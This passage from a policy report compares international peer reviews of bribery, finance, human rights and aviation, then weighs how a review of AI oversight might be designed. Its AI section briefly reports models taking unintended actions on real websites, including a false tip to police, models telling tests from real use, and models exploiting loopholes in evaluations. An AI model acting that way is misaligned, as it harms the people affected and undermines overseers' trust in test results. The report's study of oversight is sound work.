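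The differences were best explained by the procedures of each review and by whether participants accepted pressure as a proper part of it. Participants' expertise did not explain them, and neither did whether participants considered peer review a legitimate way to monitor states. The policy area and the host organisation did not explain them either, which is encouraging for anyone designing a new review because it suggests that pressure can arise outside the OECD and on subjects other than corruption.

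Acceptance is harder to design than procedures. In the UN anti-corruption review, several Western European delegates thought the purpose was to hold states to the convention, and that this justified pressure. Several delegates from other regions thought the purpose was for states to learn from one another, and that pressure had no place. Acceptance and procedures also affect each other. States that dislike pressure bargain for rules that prevent it, as some did in the Doha talks, while delegates who spend years in a demanding review may come to find it normal. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether acceptance shaped the procedures or the procedures shaped acceptance.

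### Three anti-corruption reviews

Jongen's *The authority of peer reviews among states* compares three reviews of the same broad subject. Besides the 45 interviews, it uses a 2015 survey that received 272 responses from 558 invitations. Participants rated their own review on a scale from one to four, and a higher score is better in every row:

| | Working Group on Bribery | GRECO | UN anti-corruption review |
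|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Accurate picture of the country | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Freedom from political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| Trust in other delegates | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| Learning | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| Identifying needs for technical help | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.85 |

The UN review scores lowest on both kinds of pressure. None of the officials interviewed mentioned peer pressure in it, and one described its meetings as "just countries reading out statements". Delegates never discuss individual country reports, so they don't know which governments have fallen behind. The scores are averages, though, and opinions vary a lot within each review. Differences between reviews account for about 12% of the variation in answers on peer pressure and 6% on bias.

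The Working Group produces the most peer pressure, but its participants consider it the most politically biased. Its procedures can't fully explain the perceived bias, because GRECO also discusses each report in plenary and denies the reviewed state a veto, yet its participants rate it the least biased. Interviewees pointed to the influence of the United States. American law was the main model for the Anti-Bribery Convention, the United States enforced it more actively than any other member, and American officials sat on the committee that steers the group. The United States also belongs to GRECO, so American membership alone doesn't make a review seem biased.

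American influence may have produced both results, because it also seems to make the group tougher on laggards. Or governments may trade favours only when a report can hurt them. Interviewees described the UN's country reviews as technical and free of favour-trading, but those reviews pose little risk to the government under review. A reputation for fairness is therefore a poor guide to effectiveness. The Working Group has the worst score for bias, but there is better evidence that it changed firms' behaviour than there is for either of the others.

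Delegates trusted one another no more in the two smaller groups than in the largest, although Jongen had expected them to. A likely reason is that specialists carry out the country reviews in all three, and prosecutors from different countries may share a professional outlook. The finding suggests that delegates to a worldwide review can trust one another despite its large membership.

The average scores for the UN review hide a regional split. African delegates gave it 3.20 for learning and Western Europeans gave it 2.50, a gap more than ten times as large as that between the highest- and lowest-rated of the three reviews. Many Western Europeans compare the UN review with GRECO or the Working Group, whereas most African delegates know no other anti-corruption review. African governments also receive much of the technical help. The scores therefore reflect what delegates expected and gained,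 as well as how the review performs.

Jongen attributes the weak pressure at UN anti-corruption meetings partly to the number of diplomats, who may not know enough about corruption to ask awkward questions. In the comparison of five reviews, however, expertise did not explain differences in pressure. The Universal Periodic Review suggests that both could be right, since diplomats do most of the talking there too, yet participants report strong pressure. Each of its meetings is about one country's record, whereas in the UN anti-corruption review even a specialist would have no country report to ask about.

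### Nine regimes side by side

The next table compares nine regimes on who reviews, what they publish, who else is heard, what happens after a review and how often reviews happen. The last column gives the highest outcome supported by evidence, with the kind of evidence in brackets. The outcomes, from lowest to highest, are implementation, compliance and an effect on the underlying problem.

| Regime | Reviewers | Findings published | Outsiders | Follow-up | Gap between full reviews | Highest outcome with evidence |
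|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group on Bribery | Two states, with OECD staff | In full | Reviewers meet them | Compulsory, can escalate | Often 5–10 years | Compliance: covered firms pay fewer bribes (comparison with other firms) |
| GRECO | State experts, with Council of Europe staff | Usually in full | Reviewers meet them | Compulsory, with deadlines | 4–5 years, on a new theme | None measured; participants report pressure |
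| UN anti-corruption review | Two states, with UN staff | Summary; the rest by consent | If the state agrees | Voluntary so far | 5 years planned, longer in practice | Implementation: new laws (governments' own accounts) |
| FATF | Trained assessors, then all members | In full, with grades | May send evidence | Compulsory, with public lists | 6 years, formerly about 10 | Implementation: new laws after listing (statistical study) |
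| Universal Periodic Review | Any state | In full | UN staff summarise their evidence | Voluntary | 4.5–5 years | Implementation: some recommendations carried out (counts) |
| Treaty bodies | Independent experts | Conclusions in full | Shadow reports | Mainly at the next review | 2–5 years on paper, often much longer | Effect: better human rights scores (statistical study) |
| OECD aid reviews | Two states, with OECD staff | In full | Reviewers consult them | Encouraged | 4–6 years | Implementation: most recommendations at least partly carried out (OECD count) |
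| IMF surveillance | IMF economists | Nearly always | Staff may consult them | At the next review | 1–2 years | None measured; borrowing costs fell after publication |
| Aviation audits | ICAO auditors | At least a one-page chart | No formal role | Correction plans and further checks | Formerly fixed, now based on risk | Compliance: fewer unmet requirements (before and after) |

There is evidence of compliance or an effect for three of the nine regimes. Each of the three uses a different kind of reviewer, but in all of them reviewers return to problems they found earlier. The Universal Periodic Review is the most open of the nine regimes, but the evidence for it shows only implementation, not compliance or an effect.

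The last column partly reflects what researchers have been able to measure, so it is not a reliable ranking of the regimes. For example, because the Universal Periodic Review has no real comparison group, it may produce more change than researchers have detected.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate a feature

Even with only two settings each, such as published or confidential, the five features would allow 32 combinations, but the table has only nine regimes. The features also tend to vary together. For instance, the Working Group and the UN anti-corruption review differ on visits, publication, follow-up and the reviewed state's veto. If one works better than the other, any of these differences could be the reason, or the features may work only in combination.

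The Working Group and GRECO are the closest match. A GRECO member can stop publication of its report and a Working Group member can't, yet participants gave both reviews the same score for public pressure. The right to refuse may do little harm when almost every government agrees to publish. But this is only one pair of reviews, and they also differ in subject and membership.

States that already want results are more likely to agree to a strict design. In the UN anti-corruption review, delegates with experience of other reviews were more willing to give up control, while those with less experience feared that one concession would lead to others. The type of problem also affects what states will accept. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade partners exchange benefits, so they have a reason to enforce each other's promises, while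 governments have no comparable interest in one another's respect for human rights. Foreign bribery is more like trade, because exporters want their rivals to follow the same rules. That shared interest could explain both why the Working Group is strict and why some members enforce the law.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by following one regime as its rules change, because most of its members stay the same. They can therefore learn more about design by comparing Phase 2 and Phase 3 of the bribery reviews than by comparing the Working Group with the UN review.

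Regimes also measure success differently. Carraro and Jongen warn that a review with higher compliance figures may have less demanding standards. The Global Forum, an OECD-based body that reviews whether countries share tax information with one another, had rated 24 of 126 jurisdictions compliant and 85 largely compliant by April 2020, but only a few countries actively enforce the Anti-Bribery Convention. This contrast is weak evidence of which review is better, because answering another tax authority's request is much easier than prosecuting a large exporter.

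The Global Forum's grades also give no evidence that a second review usually brings improvement. Among jurisdictions it had graded twice, 12 had improved, 13 had got worse and 37 had stayed the same. The share of good grades alone would not show how little the grades had changed. A tougher second review could, however, hide real progress.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

Some reviews carry penalties that come from outside the review. The best-studied case is FATF, which publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks treat a listed country as risky and move money elsewhere, which gives its government a financial reason to reform. Morse finds that listing led international banks to do this and significantly increased the number of states with laws against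 terrorist financing.

If that is right, the review can easily get credit for changes that banks caused. A listed country has also been visited, graded and closely followed up, so when it passes a new law, these steps seem to have worked, even if the finance ministry acted only because foreign banks were leaving. Another regime could copy FATF's visits and grades exactly and get much less from them, because no bank would respond to the results.

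Researchers disagree about whether banks leave listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) question the market explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, and they re-examine Morse's figures in the published version. Morse had estimated that listing reduced a country's cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of international bank lending, by about 14%, but gaps in the economic data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When Case-Ruchala and Nance left out the control variables, they could include all 47 and 88 countries that were never listed. The estimated fall shrank to between 2% and 3% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In their most careful models, they also found no clear fall in foreign investment or World Bank aid.

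People who help banks vet customers said in interviews that a list of countries adds little, because banks already have to consult many lists, often conflicting ones, and specialist companies sell them detailed information about individual clients. A group of large global banks publishes a standard questionnaire for assessing other banks, and none of its 107 questions is about FATF's lists.

However, this evidence doesn't rule out a market penalty. In the most careful model of quarterly bank data, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which easily includes Morse's estimate. Case-Ruchala and Nance also accept that governments respond to the lists, but think governments reform because they believe listing is expensive, whether or not it is.

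Both explanations make it hard to compare regimes, because in each one governments act to avoid losing money. A better test of the review itself would compare later reforms in countries that FATF had listed with those in unlisted countries whose evaluations were equally poor. If the unlisted countries reformed just as much, the evaluation would deserve more of the credit.

Money seems to matter for other kinds of assessment too. In 2014, AidData, a research group that studies development aid, asked policymakers why some outside assessments had influenced their governments. Assessments of individual countries had more influence when a country's performance had direct financial consequences. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports that Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties across many fields and found that enforcement mechanisms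 were the main thing negotiators could change to make a treaty more effective.

Reviews can't impose penalties themselves, but American prosecutions reinforce the bribery reviews, and foreign restrictions on airlines reinforce the aviation audits. The human rights treaty bodies have no comparable support. Evidence that repeated review improved human rights is therefore especially valuable, though it is less secure than the evidence on bribery.

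### The features ranked by strength of evidence

Follow-up has the strongest support because evidence from quite different regimes agrees. Human rights scores rose with repeated review, aviation supervision had improved by the auditors' second visit, and a repeat evaluation kept Britain's bribery law on the agenda. One delegate who attended both the Working Group and the UN review told Jongen that officials work towards a progress report when they know one is due at the OECD, whereas the UN process ends with the recommendations.

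None of this isolates the effect of follow-up. Phase 2 of the bribery reviews also included follow-up but had no detectable effect on bribery. Follow-up probably achieves more when reviewers ask what prosecutors have done, as they did from Phase 3, than when they only ask whether parliament has passed a law.

Publication ranks second among the features that go with change. Borrowing costs fell after the IMF began to publish country reports, and governments outlawed human trafficking in response to public grades, but neither result shows that conduct changed. Much of the improvement in aviation supervision came before ICAO made its audits public.

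Governments may need to see one another's results even if the public does not. In *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, Jongen (2021) reports that 84% of respondents in the Working Group thought it would be hard to learn what other members were doing without it. Jongen treats this openness as a condition for pressure, and the lack of pressure in the UN anti-corruption review fits that account.

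The choice of reviewer comes third. Researchers have studied it closely, but they have mostly measured participants' opinions and accepted recommendations rather than changes in conduct. States seem better at applying pressure and experts at getting the facts right, and there is some evidence of changed conduct whether the reviewers are states, experts or permanent staff. The case for specialists over diplomats is a little stronger. Participants consider specialists more objective, and Carraro and Jongen add that specialists are more likely to take what they learn back to the ministries that have to act on it, because diplomats usually work at a mission abroad.

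Evidence on outsiders is weaker still, although there are good reasons to include them. Newspapers, judges and legislators have used findings from human rights reviews, and participants generally think outside evidence makes reports fairer and more complete. In Ghana's African peer review, independent research institutes rather than officials wrote the national report, and those involved considered it highly objective. No study has compared otherwise similar reviews with and without outsiders to see whether conduct differed.

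Such a study would need to measure how much influence outsiders had, not just whether they were present. Governments allowed some outside involvement in 89% of the UN anti-corruption reviews completed in the first cycle, but they decided whom to involve. FATF accepts written evidence from civil society groups before a visit, but the UNCAC Coalition notes that FATF doesn't tell the groups whether assessors used their evidence.

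Frequency comes last because the best evidence concerns the number of reviews a country has had, not the time between them. Frequent reviews also take up time on both sides. Carraro and Jongen report that countries that take part in several anti-corruption reviews tend to be less enthusiastic and more often send incomplete or late information. They also describe the OECD-led reviews of rules against corporate tax avoidance, some of which take place every year without visits. Well over a hundred members could comment on one another in these reviews, but in the 2017 review of one standard, no country received comments from more than ten others.

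## How AI differs and what international review of it exists

At the end of 2026, none of the main international arrangements for AI is a working peer review. Companies describe their own safety practices on an OECD website, government institutes test AI models together, and scientists summarise research for the UN. A Council of Europe convention comes closest, because governments that join it must report to one another, but no report is due yet.

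| Arrangement | Who examines whom | Publication | Outsiders | Follow-up | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody; organisations describe themselves | Every report, unedited | Can read the reports | None for individual organisations | Yearly updates invited |
| Joint testing by AI institutes | Government institutes test AI models | Mainly lessons about testing methods | Researchers help some institutes | Guidance on testing | At least three exercises since 2024 |
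| Council of Europe AI convention | States report to all other parties | Not yet settled | Public hearings possible | Not yet settled | Within two years of joining, then periodically |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Scientists summarise research and governments discuss it | Panel's reports and briefs | Companies and campaigners can join the dialogue | None for individual states | Yearly |

### Companies reporting on themselves

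The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 and used it to write a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD how to monitor whether they follow the code. This led to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports, which covered subjects such as risk management, transparency and safety research.

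OECD staff do far less here than in the bribery or aid reviews. According to the OECD, they publish each report in full and do not "review, screen, verify, or redact" it, so organisations must leave out anything confidential. A company can give a flattering account of its testing without the OECD asking for the results.

By late November 2026 the website listed 60 reports, 35 of them from that year. The organisations that reported in 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school. None of the 60 came from China. When the OECD launched a simpler version in May, more than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including the French developer Mistral (OECD (2026)). Taking part is voluntary, and six months later the site still had no report from Mistral.

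Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, lists recommendations for later rounds, including more comparable answers and more openness about auditing, so that readers can distinguish what a company has done from what it intends to do. Even unchecked reports have some value, because a company that misdescribes its practices in public gives its employees and customers a statement they can contradict. But the process stops at self-reporting, which is only the first step of a review.

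### Governments testing models together

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government AI institutes set up in 2024, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). In a pilot exercise, members of the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested a model on two software platforms and compared how differences in method affected the results. The network published findings about the testing procedure but not about the model's performance.

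Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next two exercises. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). The other examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools (Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). The United States belongs to the network, but UK AISI did not name it among the participants in the exercise on agents.

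At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed to focus on the science of measurement and dropped "safety" from the network's name (CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). They have since published areas of agreement on automated tests and, in July 2026, best practices for running tests and finding errors in them.

The institutes don't review one another or issue joint verdicts on developers. Their work could still matter a great deal to a future review, because reviewers need an agreed testing method before they can hold anyone to the findings. Without one, if two institutes get different results from the same model, a government can dismiss the worse result as a fault in the test.

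### A treaty that requires reports

The Council of Europe's AI convention is meant to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference decides the format and procedure for these reports, so it could appoint reviewers and question governments, as GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, does, or it could file the reports without reviewing them.

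The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By September the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and Japan (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026). In mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed no date of entry into force for the EU (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). A government that joined now would not have to submit its first report until 2028.

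Those reports may also leave out much of what worries governments about the most advanced AI. The convention exempts national security and research on systems not yet in use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights. Governments must address risks from private companies but can choose how. The EU attached a declaration on this point when it ratified.

### The UN panel and dialogue

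The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research in a yearly report. On 22 November 2026 it also released a brief on helping countries build AI expertise. The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models work less well and can be less safe in many of them (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The panel's experts assess the state of knowledge rather than any country's performance, so their work is not expert review.

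Governments discuss AI in a separate Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI. The dialogue gives these countries a say, but it doesn't require any government to answer questions about its own record.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company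 Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions.

The signatories together commit to meeting safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The passage that applies only to developers is weaker. In it, the companies agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements. A company could therefore decide that a model doesn't need outside testing, or offer evaluators only the access they already have.

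Seven weeks earlier, 22 political leaders had gone further in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking for mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. No company signed that appeal. The companies may have signed in Paris only because the wording there was softer, though the two texts don't show who asked for the softer wording.

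The Paris signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to explore whether a mechanism for sharing information about serious incidents would help. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and assigned nobody to check whether they keep their promises. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not, and none of the three provides a procedure for it. The French group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. The declaration states intentions and does not set up a review, though developers would be easier to compare if they used the standard format.

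### The call for a global framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and support for countries that lack expertise. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

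This is a proposal for negotiations, and an inspectorate, an expert body or other states could carry out the oversight. A year is very little time to choose among them. For comparison, governments adopted the UN Convention against Corruption in 2003 and did not agree on how to review it until 2009. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and in late November the UN had not yet selected a successor.

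An AFP report in the Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. It said that American regulators were unlikely to intervene and that US technology executives had agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety in September. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower development that month, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead.

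### What makes AI harder to review

Most of the evidence about an AI model, such as its training records, internal test results and logs of what it did, belongs to the company that built it, whereas an OECD reviewer who wants to know why a bribery case collapsed can ask the prosecutor. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to *Fortune* (October 2026). Foreign reviewers visiting American officials in August would probably have heard nothing about the incident.

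Peer review is also designed for equals, and very few countries have a leading AI developer. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. A Norwegian official reviewing American oversight of AI would have little reason to fear an equally searching review of Norway, so the official could be more candid and less tempted to trade favours. But this imbalance also gives the United States and China less reason to take part, since they would bear most of the scrutiny, and other governments have few ways to make them.

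Qualified reviewers are scarce. Only ten governments, counting the EU, belong to the institutes' network, and in September the 22 leaders said that every region needed access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". Reviewers also depend on the companies they test. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has tested models before release, but it can hardly do so unless the developer supplies a copy. A reviewer who loses a developer's goodwill may therefore lose access, a problem that aviation authorities don't have with airlines.

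AI models change faster than most reviews can follow. Italy's aid review, for example, took nine months. In April 2026 an AI model broke through the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By 1 December two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The test had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same to a well-defended company. But a report based on evidence from April would have badly understated what models could do by December.

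Results like these are also difficult to publish in full. The public has good reason to know that a model can break into a company's network, but a full record of how it did so could help criminals. A developer may also object that the record reveals trade secrets. The Hiroshima framework avoids the problem by barring confidential material, and the Paris signatories promise only "non-sensitive" findings. ICAO can publish safety results while keeping its security audits confidential, but a single AI test may cover both safety and security.

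The least familiar difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Reviewers therefore can't be sure that a model that behaves well in a test would act the same way with real users, although the finding doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes models that distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

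Inspectors in older review systems face a similar problem with people. A power station's staff may follow every rule while inspectors are watching, but the inspectors can compare what they see with maintenance records and accidents. Reviewers of AI would also need records of how a model behaved in ordinary use, and those records belong to the company too.

### Proposals that borrow from older fields

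Politicians who compare AI with nuclear technology usually have inspections in mind rather than peer review. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits.

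The 22 leaders' appeal is more cautious. It invites UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

Inspection is attractive because it doesn't depend on a government's willingness to admit a problem. But while nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it and send it abroad over the internet. The politics also differ, since Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even while they competed. By contrast, in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the American president's message was that only beating China matters.

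Guterres argued to the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers of these technologies to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). This is an argument for supervising companies, but ICAO audits governments, not aircraft makers. The comparison with aviation could therefore support either direct inspection of AI developers or a review of the governments responsible for them.

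Robert Trager and colleagues chose the second option in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation, modelled on FATF, ICAO and ICAO's counterpart for shipping, that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting common standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could stop selling them specialised chips. This would give each government a commercial reason to supervise its developers properly, and the international reviewers would not need to handle all of the companies' secrets. Macron has since similarly argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market.

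FATF's lists give this idea some support, since governments have changed their laws to stay off them. But a trade penalty would work best against small countries that need foreign markets. The United States and China have huge markets of their own, and a government that banned American AI could seriously harm its own businesses. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods a company had made with the help of an uncertified model.

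Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and whose members, including the United States and China, review one another's financial regulation. Financial supervisors routinely handle confidential information about companies, so finance may be a better model for AI than foreign aid or human rights. But governments created the board in 2009, just after a financial crisis had hurt most of its members. No AI accident has yet given the leading powers a similar reason to cooperate.

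Some people who want stronger controls are impatient with all of this. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a September statement for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, says governments should buy a foreign company's models only if they can cut them off in an emergency. A small country could write that into a contract without waiting for a new institution, if the seller agreed.

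Poorer countries may want an international body to offer more than protection. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for shared regional pools of computing power, and Microsoft's Brad Smith said AI needed to spread faster in the global South. An AI review that offered criticism without the kind of technical help that comes with the UN anti-corruption review would give these countries much less reason to join.

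## Design choices for an international review of AI

### What to review

Reviewers could examine AI companies, the governments that oversee them, or both. Companies hold most of the evidence, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that international rules for the most powerful models can focus on five to ten of them. Some of these companies may welcome outside testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test models before release. The talks followed an essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body similar to the one US securities firms use to police their own brokers.

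An industry body could find faults in a model but couldn't make a government act on them. If an international body sent its own inspectors into a company, officials from rival states might handle the company's trade secrets, and its home government could turn the inspectors away. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries reduces both problems by leaving inspections to national regulators. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also points to finance, aviation and shipping as models for monitoring governments' rules.

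Many governments have little AI oversight to review. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eleven provisions on losing control of AI. Only five applied before a model's release, and all five came from the EU. Assessments by public authorities took place after release and placed no duty on the developer.

The best choice is probably to review the government and use companies' records to test its oversight. Reviewers would pick a few decisions by each leading developer, such as a model release or the handling of an incident, and find out what the authorities knew and when, and what they did. That way, a government couldn't get a good report just for having good laws. Independent auditors could examine the companies in more depth, and reviewers would check whether the government reads the audits and acts on them.

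Only countries that host a leading developer would need the full review. The Geneva foundation ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules only for AI systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. It compares this with the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments set common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banks to national rules. Military systems would stay outside the review, as they do in Trager and colleagues' proposal. This exclusion leaves a large gap, and a government might label a project military to keep reviewers away.

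In a federal country, reviewers would also have to visit state governments. A team that visited only Washington, for example, would miss California's choices in carrying out its 2025 law on advanced AI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that those choices affect the rest of the United States and other countries.

Reviewers also need a standard. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public information to assess how prepared countries are, with indicators such as a national AI safety institute, a dedicated budget and published oversight reports. These would suit a desk study, but a country could have all three and still fail to stop the release of a dangerous model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) ties each score to a specific provision and gives credit for what a rule does, whatever its name. That would make it easier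 to compare a country that has one general AI law with the United States, which relies on testing and conditions for government purchases. A review should also look at results, such as how soon the authorities learn of a serious incident and whether they have ever made a developer change or delay a release.

### How far the bribery reviews can serve as a model

The Working Group on Bribery comes closest to this design because it judges states by how they police companies. In both bribery and AI, governments are tempted to go easy on companies that bring in money from abroad, and a company may break the rules even if its government enforces them.

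The politics of an AI review could also resemble those of the Anti-Bribery Convention. As Crippa and colleagues recount, in 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials, and the companies complained that this put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. In 1988 the United States amended the law to require negotiations with other countries, and the convention followed in 1997. An AI developer that pays for thorough safety tests has a similar reason to want its competitors tested.

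The comparison with the bribery reviews is weakest on the standard itself, because governments broadly agree on what a bribe is but not on how safe a model must be before release. Prosecutors can also reconstruct a past bribe, while AI oversight aims to prevent harm that may never have happened before, so a clean record proves little. Most members of the Working Group have exporters and can expect similar scrutiny, whereas few countries have a leading AI developer. American prosecutors reinforced the bribery reviews by pursuing foreign companies, but an AI review would start without such an enforcer. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which discusses the audits used in aviation and shipping, warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

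### Choosing the reviewers

The best review team seems to be a mix of officials from two other countries, technical specialists and a secretariat that drafts the report. Such a team could combine pressure from other states with the accuracy of experts, although no study shows that mixed teams change conduct more than other teams do.

The secretariat should assign the examining countries by a published rule. Under the OECD's guide to the bribery reviews, one of the two examining countries should have a legal system similar to the reviewed state's if possible, and one should have taken part in its previous review. Each member examines two others per cycle, so none can leave the work to the rest. Even the largest members accept examiners from smaller ones. For example, Argentina and Britain examined the United States in its two-year follow-up, with help from two OECD legal analysts (OECD (2025)).

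In a review of AI, one of the two examining countries should have an institute that tests models, and the other should mainly use models made elsewhere. Officials from the second country might know less about testing, but they would have more reason to ask who warns foreign customers when something goes wrong.

Many people who know enough to question an AI developer have worked for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of AI companies, with auditors required to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. The same rules would suit reviewers, though they would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

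Reviews between rival powers are harder to arrange, because the United States is unlikely to let a Chinese official read an American developer's test records, and China is just as unlikely to allow the reverse. The rules could keep direct rivals off the review team but let them question the reviewed state in plenary, where nobody handles the technical evidence.

### Access and control of the text

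A state that joins should guarantee reviewers a visit, meetings with any official they ask for and the records they need. It should also give up any veto over the report. Phase 2 of the bribery reviews suggests that these rules may not change conduct by themselves, but they make an accurate report more likely.

For AI, the guarantee has to go further because the government may not have the evidence. Each member would need a law that lets its regulator obtain test results, incident logs and release decisions from developers and show them to reviewers. If a company refuses, reviewers could use a rule from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In a review of a government, the report would record the refusal and treat the government's claim as unproven. The government would then have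 a reason to side with the reviewers against the company.

The government and the company should both have a chance to correct errors of fact. The OECD's guide warns reviewed countries that this is not "an opportunity to rewrite the report". The other members would then adopt the report without needing the reviewed state's consent. But if they must all agree, a rule known as consensus minus one, a single ally can still block a criticism, and a country with a leading developer may have allies that depend on its technology. Requiring a large majority may be safer.

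### Confidential evidence and public findings

Reviewers should keep the technical evidence confidential but publish their findings. Evidence from other regimes suggests that publication adds pressure, though the evidence that it changes conduct is weaker.

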